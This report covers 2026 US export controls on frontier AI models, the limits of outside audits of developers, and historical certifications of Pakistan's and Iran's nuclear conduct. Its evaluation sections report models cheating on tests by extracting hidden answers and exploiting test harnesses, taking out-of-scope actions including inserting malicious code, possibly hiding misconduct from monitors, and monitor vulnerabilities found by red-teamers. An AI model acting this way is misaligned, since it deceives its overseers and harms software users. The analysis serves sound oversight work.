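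On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex listed these organisations, whose foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the list "at any time" and that nobody had made clear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.

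Mythos came back first, which is odd because it is the version with fewer safeguards and the flaw Amazon found was in Fable. The determination makes sense only if "safeguards" meant mainly the choice of users. A power company that uses Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in its own software is unlikely to pass it to a foreign army, even if the model is easy to manipulate. The determination was therefore about a list of customers and did not confirm that Anthropic had fixed its model.

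### The letter of 30 June, line by line

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. The passages that reporters and lawyers have quoted do several different jobs.

| What the letter states | What kind of statement it is | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The June controls are withdrawn and exports need no licence | A legal act, which takes effect because the Secretary says so | Whether the models are available again |
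| The department's export bureau evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by both models | A report of fact | Almost nothing, without the evaluation |
| Anthropic will proactively detect and address security risks | A promise | Little, since "proactively" has no measure |
| Anthropic will work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models | A promise | Whether any standards appear |
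| Anthropic will tell the government about malicious activity | A promise | Whether it reported a given incident, if officials disclose that |
| The department may reconsider and reimpose a licence | A reservation of power | Nothing in advance |

The letter's main factual claim is that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export bureau, carried out an evaluation. The passage quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* doesn't state the result, so readers have to infer it from the lifting of the controls. The word "now" in the passage suggests that the risks had changed since 12 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable that, it says, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it reports no comparable change to Mythos. Either Anthropic's promises had lowered the risk from Mythos, or officials had come to think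 the risk was never as high as they had thought.

The strongest technical support for lifting the controls comes from CAISI, but it is known only through Anthropic's account. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is probably accurate, since a company that had just got its models back would be foolish to invent a verdict from the department that took them away. But Anthropic is an interested party, and it paraphrases CAISI's verdict without giving a failure rate or describing the tests. Within three weeks, the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) had repeated the claim as fact. A judgement about safeguards also does not settle the question that the letter addresses, because diversion depends on who gets access as well.

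Read literally, CAISI's opinion is awkward for the government because it also covers the old safeguards, which the June order treated as inadequate. Anthropic does not say when CAISI reached that opinion. If it was before 12 June, the White House either overruled its own testers or never asked them. If it was afterwards, the government shut down a commercial product before testing its safeguards.

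The promises would be hard to enforce fairly. Frenkel and Swanson list the same three that appear in the table, but Anthropic's own post lists four commitments in much more detail: early access to its models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. If Anthropic gave officials early access to its next model but held back some of the computing power, it might break its published commitment without breaking anything in the letter, and outsiders could not tell which text the department would apply.

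Under the letter, controls can return "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition is so broad that the department would never need the second. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and offers Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. A finding that Anthropic had broken its commitments would be a compliance judgement, but the quoted text does not require any evaluator to examine the evidence first.

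In public, Lutnick gave reasons that had less to do with diversion. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) describes a September interview in which he was asked whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive. He answered, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". Lutnick was publicly vouching for a developer's conduct, which is roughly what an executive certification does. But he was describing the company's relationship with the government, and his remarks didn't show whether Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

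### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI's case left even less of a paper trail. On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, the company launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. It explained that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that officials had asked it to begin with a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. (These statements appear in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.)

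None of the accounts names the official who made the request or the one who withdrew it, and none gives a statute, a test result or a reason for the change of mind in those twelve days. It is also unclear whether officials had a say in choosing the partners or were only told who they were. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls them "government-approved".

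OpenAI had reasons to describe this as cooperation, since it wanted a broad launch soon and had just watched a rival lose its best models overnight. Mayer Brown quotes the company calling the preview a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability". Axios reported that the company had also called such government reviews unsustainable. OpenAI's public statement is probably better evidence of what it thought it needed from officials than of whether the review was any good.

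The executive order's framework was supposed to make these decisions more consistent. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. Because the benchmark is also secret, the public won't know what tests a cleared model had to pass, or whether a rival's model had to pass the same tests.

### Is this a licensing system?

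The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without a law from Congress. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but it objects to unchecked power in the hands of an administration that had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused some military uses of its models. It warns that if officials secretly choose which trusted partners get early access, they could give one political party a powerful new model before an election and deny it to the other.

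Five senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, made a milder version of the case in a 3 August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accept that the government may have had real security concerns but call its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They fear that customers who can't rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones, and they report that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons. Their nine questions include what chance a company has to rebut a finding, and how officials record their requests for changes to a model, including informal requests.

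The executive order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is fairly narrow, though critics often quote it against the administration. It provides that "nothing in this section" authorises such a requirement, which doesn't stop officials from using powers they already have under other laws. A later clause, as printed in the Federal Register, preserves the authority that other laws give to agencies. Commerce therefore didn't violate the order on 12 June, though a developer who had read the disclaimer as a promise ten days earlier could fairly feel misled.

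The government's case has to be pieced together from its order, its letters and what officials have told reporters. A way to bypass the safeguards of a model already in public use can spread within hours, while an ordinary rule takes months to make. Officials can't explain a safeguard's weakness in public without helping people exploit it, and a published benchmark would let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. A letter to one company is easy to reverse, and Lutnick reversed this one in stages within three weeks. Mayer Brown says these improvised measures don't prevent the department from later publishing a technical threshold for every developer.

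These arguments justify some of the decisions better than others. The need for speed is a decent defence of the 12 June decision, if the danger was what officials feared. It is a weak defence of the GPT-5.6 decision, because the model was not yet on sale and officials had time to write down their reasons before anyone could misuse it. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the bypass itself, but it hardly explains why the public can't know which agency tested a model. Flexibility helps a company that gets its licence requirement lifted more than it helps a rival trying to work out how to avoid one.

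The word "licensing" was literally accurate for Anthropic for eighteen days in June, because the letter required it to apply for a licence. Whether the word also fits OpenAI depends on whether the company could have refused. The think tank is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, and this is very likely. But OpenAI hasn't said it acted out of fear, and two companies are weak evidence of a pattern.

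Anthropic's post of 30 June may be the best evidence of informal control. From that day, the company needed no licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone, but it wrote that it would "continue to coordinate with the government" on which further partners, in the United States and abroad, should get the model.

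## What can outside experts establish about a developer's compliance?

Officials published little of the technical evidence behind their decisions in June 2026, and even with fuller disclosure, outsiders could have learned only what that evidence established. An official who wants to vouch for a developer can ask outside experts whether the company followed its own safety framework, whether the framework is adequate, or whether a particular model is safe enough. Experts can often settle whether the company followed its framework, and they can offer a reasoned judgement on whether the framework is adequate. When they assess a model's safety, they can usually report only what they tried and what happened.

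### Compliance, adequacy and safety

A safety framework is a company's written rules for keeping the risks of its models acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough.

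Suppose the framework of Larkfield, the invented developer, requires a hacking test before each release and forbids release if the model scores above 60. A compliance reviewer needs the dated test result, the record of the release decision, and some assurance that nobody altered either. This evidence leaves little room for dispute. A clause that requires "appropriate monitoring" is harder to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating such clauses into specific controls and checking each one, or into processes and grading how mature each is. This makes a review easier to repeat, but the person who translates the clauses determines much of the result before the review begins.

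A reviewer cannot tell from Larkfield's records whether 60 is the right limit. The reviewer would have to work out who might misuse the model, what else those people would need, and how much harm they could do. Two competent reviewers could read the same evidence correctly and still disagree, especially as the field has no accepted criteria detailed enough to settle the disagreement.

Whether the model is safe enough depends on how people will use it later, including in ways no tester has thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The model could therefore behave worse than it did in any test. Deciding whether it is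 safe enough also requires weighing the harm against the benefits, which is the official's job.

### Methods and access

In a capability test, evaluators give the model a task and score the result. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses 95 narrow hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty, plus simulated networks in which a model must chain several steps together. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that this gap is within the margin of error, so an official who certified that GPT-5.5 was the more dangerous model would be claiming more than the evidence shows.

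In a safeguard test, evaluators try to get a protected model to do what its developer has blocked. UK AISI found a way past the protections of every system it tested for a December 2025 report, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Such a result shows a safeguard can fail, but an official also needs to know how much effort and skill the bypass took.

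Evaluators also inspect records, such as incident reports and minutes of release decisions, and interview staff about how the company really made those decisions. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers, but warn that employees may also censor themselves.

Evaluators' access limits what they can conclude. Through the public interface, an evaluator could learn how Larkfield's finished product responds to requests, but could not discover the name lookups that the model sent outside its test network. Testing a version without refusals or filters might show that the model can send them. The evaluator needs the logs to learn whether it did so between July and September. Even perfect logs can't show that Larkfield ran nothing else, so the evaluator would also have to account for the company's computing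 hardware and check that no large block of use is missing from the logs.

Most evaluators have had access near the low end of this range. At the end of 2025 they typically had the same access as ordinary users, and seldom had more than a few weeks. Some have since gained much more access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk team. Anthropic's staff may speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models.

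### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Problems the auditor can detect | Problems the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
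| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
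| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that the designers of the checks did not know about | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Below AAL-3, auditors can catch a careless company but have to assume that it isn't deceiving them. At AAL-1 they take most of the company's statements at face value, so a company that lies can still get a clean report. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

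An AAL-2 audit takes months, so boards will have at best limited assurance for their first reviews under the White House Accord, unless their company's evaluators started early, as METR did at Anthropic.

People who work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that would carry out these audits helped write the proposal, and they stand to gain if companies buy more audits. But they rate the field's existing work at the bottom of their own scale, which does little to promote their services.

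The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in its findings, not whether those findings are favorable. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and report with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. If an official announces that a developer "achieved AAL-2", the public learns only how thorough the audit was.

### One model, three measurements

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an official could draw many different statements from one set of runs. METR (2026) published it on 26 June, the day the model's limited preview began. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem) and written answers to a questionnaire.

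METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time. Testers estimate this by giving a model tasks of many lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can run unattended for ten hours.

The difficulty was that GPT-5.6 Sol did what METR calls cheating, which means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

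How testers score cheating can change a model's measured horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If the cheats count as failures, it succeeds 30% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If they count as successes, it succeeds 70% of the time and its horizon is longer. If the testers discard them, it succeeds on three of the remaining six tasks and its horizon is exactly 20 hours, but that estimate is based on less data.

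The table gives METR's actual estimates, with a sentence that an official might be tempted to sign on the strength of each.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range | A tempting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | "Independent tests place the model behind others already in use." |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | "Independent tests show that the model can do nearly two weeks' work." |
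| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | "Independent tests show that the model can do more than six weeks' work." |

An official could cite METR and sign the top sentence to get the model released, or the bottom one to have it held back. Either would mislead, because METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The range in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. The last figure is also far longer than the tasks METR trusts.

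More careful statistics wouldn't settle whether to score a cheat as a failure or a success. Scoring it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, while scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The failure rule is sensible for estimating how much honest work a customer will get. For someone worried about runaway agents, the exploits probably matter more than the horizon.

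METR did reach a conclusion that officials could use. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based this on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. An accurate certificate would state that METR could not measure the model reliably and judged, partly from the developer's own figures, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An official could reasonably approve or refuse a release on that basis.

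### Findings that outsiders made themselves

Outside experts can establish, without relying on developers, that frontier models break the rules of tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI ran five models 475 times each on hacking exercises, and all five tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, a difference of about seven runs, which could easily be chance. METR's ranking of Sol as the worst offender therefore may not hold on other tests. METR thinks the rate depends partly on the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

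In August 2026, UK AISI reported finding 19 actions outside the permitted scope in another 122 runs across seven models. In the most serious incident, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters against hacking, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). In later simulations, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

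OpenAI (2026) explained in a 4 August post about outside hacking evaluations that some testers lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capability, so the results don't show how it ordinarily behaves in public products. An official certifying the public product should take this caution seriously. It is much less relevant if the official is certifying compliance with a promise that covers training and testing, where models often run without those safeguards.

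### Claims that rest on the developer

Outsiders know far less about what happens inside the companies. METR credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol and with not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. But the access METR lists would not have let it verify how OpenAI trained the model, and METR learned of the internal incidents because OpenAI shared them.

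The incidents reassured METR in one respect, because the model's misbehaviour was fairly blatant and OpenAI caught it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks nobody can tell from ordinary testing before release whether a fall in reported incidents means that models are behaving better or hiding their misconduct better. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. Without that work, an official would have had only OpenAI's account of how well the system performed.

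System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often make it hard to separate the two kinds of claim. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in the abstract and that many leave out details of method. The claims are easier to separate in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because METR reviewed its section on AI automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its own tests, its monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of its staff's use of AI.

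In its May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's conclusion may still be correct, but METR established that the argument for it was weak. Outsiders can often do this even when they can't collect better data. If an official wrote that METR had "reviewed" the report, the statement would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

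### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Developers usually choose their own evaluators and often pay them, so an auditor may be lenient to keep a contract. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialised auditor could hardly keep each client below that share.

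Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled funding standards, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

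METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It therefore still depends on their goodwill, since a company that dislikes a report could refuse access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues suggest having insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy pay auditors instead, though they acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well these would work and don't endorse any one of them. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate estimates of risk, but their losses stop at the policy limit, so they may care less about a catastrophe than the public does.

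Evaluators' publication rights vary widely even within one company. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier do not. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, can publish assessments that Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may tell readers whether it thinks they were justified.

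METR had weaker rights when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for secrets, and it says it did not change any of its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Officials who cite such work should repeat the warning.

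On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

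Interviews remain the most easily undermined source of evidence. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who believe Balesni's will tell an auditor less.

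Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and misunderstanding, but it also means that some of Apollo's published findings may rest on an attestation from the company it is assessing.

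## What happened when US officials had to certify a foreign government's conduct?

Apollo has to rely partly on what OpenAI tells it when it assesses OpenAI, and American presidents have long had a similar problem with foreign governments. Congress has often required a president to certify another government's conduct before aid or arms sales can go ahead, although that government controls much of the evidence and may be lying. Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s is the best-documented case, because officials have since declassified enough papers for outsiders to compare the certificates with the advice presidents received. Certification went wrong in different ways in the later disputes over Iran's nuclear deal in 2017 and Israel's use of American weapons in 2024.

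### Pakistan and the word "possess"

The Symington amendment of 1976 barred aid to countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that began enriching uranium for weapons. The Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan under this law in 1979, after discovering its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and American help began reaching the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. The Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the amendment for five years, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), a guide to the declassified papers.

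By 1985 some senators, including the Ohio Democrat John Glenn, were proposing a new condition that would require the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. It is hard to see how Reagan could have signed that, since his Secretary of State, George Shultz, had warned him in 1982 of "overwhelming evidence" that Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, was breaking his assurances. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* recounts that the White House and its supporters won a weaker version, backed by the Republican senator Larry Pressler.

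Under the Pressler amendment, the president had to certify each year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid "will reduce significantly the risk" that it would possess one. The version now in the U.S. Code covers only military aid. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* describes these as two certifications, "one factual and one judgemental". The amendment did not define "possess" and originally gave the president no power to waive the requirement.

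The missing definition mattered because a country can store a bomb's parts separately and put them together in an afternoon. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set out the administration's view in a secret memo to the national security adviser, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986). He wrote that possession covered both a finished bomb and a complete set of parts that Pakistan could quickly assemble.

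Adelman thought Pakistan was getting close to that line. Zia had promised not to enrich uranium above 5%, far below what a bomb needs, and had then lied about breaking the promise. Pakistan had now made enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb, which Adelman called the last major obstacle. He could not see what basis his agency would have for a convincing certification. But he did not write that Pakistan possessed a device. Besides enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient to get, a bomb needs explosives, a trigger and machined metal parts, and Adelman did not discuss whether Pakistan had those ready.

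Other officials reached different conclusions. In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on a source's claim that Pakistan had "produced an atomic weapon in early October" with Chinese help. The agency had received similar reports and was trying to confirm this one. In a briefing book the following July, the State Department estimated that the Kahuta plant could produce enough uranium for several devices a year, but assessed that Pakistan had none. It called the annual certification "very problematic" unless Pakistan quietly restrained its enrichment to help convince Congress. Restraint would have had little bearing on whether Pakistan already had a bomb, so the officials were evidently also considering the clause on risk, or what Congress would believe.

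Reagan certified in October 1986 that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. About a week later, a newspaper report preserved in CIA files, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, described intelligence that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5% and was "two screwdriver turns" from a complete bomb. If that was right, Pakistan possessed a device under the administration's own definition, even though it had not finished assembling a bomb.

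### The certificate of December 1987

In July 1987 US customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium, a metal used in bombs, and a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. Another law, the Solarz amendment, cut off aid to any country that illegally tried to obtain such material in the United States, directly or through agents. State Department lawyers wanted the president to have as much discretion as possible, perhaps including the freedom to wait for the trial. Representative Stephen Solarz replied that Congress had intended the president to act once he believed the evidence made a violation more likely than not. Adelman complained that the lawyers might "lawyer their way around" the amendment.

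In August, Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that American information showed enrichment above 90% at Kahuta. Zia laughed this off and said the US government "will have to accept my word", but he agreed to another meeting where Pakistani and American officials would discuss the 5% limit.

The Pressler certificate came due that autumn, while Congress was considering a six-year, $4 billion aid programme (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan*). Shultz wanted Reagan to "now certify" that Pakistan had no device (Adelman, 1987, *Certification on Pakistan*). Adelman asked Reagan to wait. Aid deliveries would not restart until December, and Adelman thought delay would keep pressure on Pakistan to stop enriching uranium and crack down on smuggling.

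In the National Security Archive's account, Adelman's November advice was about timing and leverage, although his 1986 memo might suggest that he told the president the certificate was false. He and Shultz were both giving policy advice on when the president should sign a statement of fact. Waiting until January might have won a concession from Pakistan, but it would not have made the statement more accurate.

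Reagan followed Shultz's advice and certified Pakistan on 17 December. His certification is one sentence that repeats the statute. *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Reagan, 1987) cites no intelligence and does not explain what he meant by "possess". On the same day, a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts, including conspiracy and the attempted export of beryllium without a licence. Eleven months later, Reagan certified Pakistan again in exactly the same words, in a memorandum with the same title (Reagan, 1988).

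The verdict did not contradict the certificate, since smuggling does not prove possession, but it made it hard to avoid applying the Solarz amendment. On 29 December the State Department's own intelligence bureau wrote that Pakistan's purchasing network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding".

Reagan dealt with that problem differently. On 15 January 1988 the White House (1988) announced that he had waived the Solarz and Symington amendments, which would otherwise have required aid to be cut off "because of activities in the nuclear weapons development area". It argued that ending aid would damage American strategic interests, destabilise South Asia and probably fail to stop the nuclear programme. The formal Symington waiver ran until 1 April 1990, and the White House sent congressional leaders a statement of specific reasons.

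Within four weeks, Reagan made two very different statements about the same aid programme. In December he had to say that Pakistan lacked a bomb and that aid was reducing the risk of its getting one, while in January he could admit to a serious problem and explain why he would pay for the Afghan war anyway. The difference in the law only partly explains the change, because a public trial had also made the smuggling difficult to deny. But the Pressler amendment offered no waiver, so Reagan could lawfully keep military aid flowing only by certifying.

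### Were the certificates false?

The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that aid to Pakistan had continued "in apparent violation" of the law, after the government released a June 1983 memo showing that the State Department already knew of an active weapons project there. The memo doesn't establish a violation, because it predates the Pressler amendment and Congress had turned down Glenn's proposal to make weapons development the test. An administration could know about the project and still truthfully certify that Pakistan had not yet built a bomb.

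Richard Barlow worked on Pakistan as a CIA counterproliferation officer and later as a Pentagon analyst. He wrote an assessment for the Pentagon that Pakistan had a nuclear weapons capability, and he says many others in the intelligence agencies agreed. According to Mother Jones' *Political Intelligence*, officials dismissed his report as alarmist. A few months later, a Pentagon official played down the country's capabilities in testimony to Congress, which was considering a $1.4 billion sale of F-16 fighter jets to Pakistan. Barlow protested to his superiors and lost his job.

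Barlow is describing his own dismissal, so his account needs independent support. The Federation of American Scientists writes that other evidence eventually corroborated his allegations about illegal exports and official attempts to conceal them. This supports his claim that officials misled Congress, but it does not show that Pakistan had a complete bomb when Reagan signed. Mother Jones reports that a senior Pakistani official admitted in 1992 that his country had been able to assemble a weapon by 1987. If so, the 1987 and 1988 certificates were probably false under the administration's broad definition of possession, whether or not Reagan's advisers knew it.

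In a later NDTV interview, *We Knew F-16s Could Carry Nukes*, Barlow said that most of his CIA colleagues were uncomfortable with the policy, but that elected officials were entitled to decide what to do with accurate intelligence. So his complaint is that members of Congress, who were also elected, had to make their choice with worse information, not that Reagan chose the Afghan war over stopping Pakistan's bomb.

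The last certificate, which President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1989, is the hardest to defend. The United States learned during 1989 that Pakistan had assembled a warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2009). If the discovery came before October, Bush certified something his own government knew to be untrue. He declined to certify in October 1990, and military aid stopped. If the discovery came after the 1989 certificate, this was his next opportunity to act on it, and he drew the right conclusion. The cutoff blocked delivery of 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered, as Pressler (1995) told the Senate, and they were still undelivered five years later.

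The 1990 refusal doesn't show whether the earlier certifications had been based on the intelligence or on US policy in Afghanistan, because both had changed. Pakistan had moved closer to a usable weapon, and aid to Pakistan mattered less to Washington after Soviet troops left Afghanistan in early 1989. Either change might have led an administration to stop certifying.

The certificates of 1986 to 1988 may well have been true if "possess" is read narrowly, because the declassified summaries show suspicion and warnings but no settled American finding before 1989 that Pakistan had assembled a bomb. The 1986 certificate looks doubtful under the definition that Adelman reported, and the 1987 certificate looks more doubtful. Readers could not tell from Reagan's one-sentence certificates which meaning he intended.

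The clause on risk was even weaker. Adelman wrote in 1986 that Pakistan's continuing work undermined the conclusion that aid reduced the risk. The State Department's theory was that a country with good conventional weapons and a strong American ally would feel less need for a bomb. Pakistan might have moved faster without the aid, and there is no way to know. But Pakistan began making bomb fuel while it was receiving the aid, and Reagan certified a significant reduction in risk without publishing any evidence for it.

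Congress was probably not fooled. It let the Symington waiver lapse in 1987 and then renewed it for two and a half years rather than the six that Reagan wanted. The certification requirement's worse effect may have been inside the administration, where it gave officials a reason to prefer a convenient denial to better information. The Wilson Center's guide concludes that they feared hearing the truth from Pakistan because knowing it would have prevented them from certifying.

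### Iran and a refusal on policy grounds

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act became law in May 2015, two months before Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Every 90 days, the president had to determine whether he could certify four things. Three concerned Iran's conduct: that it was "transparently, verifiably, and fully implementing" the deal, that it had cured any material breach, and that it had done nothing that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme. The fourth was that suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done and vital to American national security.

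Inspectors can supply evidence on Iran's conduct, but they cannot say whether the deal was worth the concessions made for it. A president could therefore accept all their findings and still refuse to certify. Refusal gave Congress 60 days to pass new sanctions under a fast procedure, but did not itself end the deal.

The Trump administration certified Iran's compliance twice, in April and July 2017. Soon after the July certification, Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* that he would be surprised if Iran were in compliance next time. Because he predicted the next finding three months ahead, it was harder to believe that the evidence decided it.

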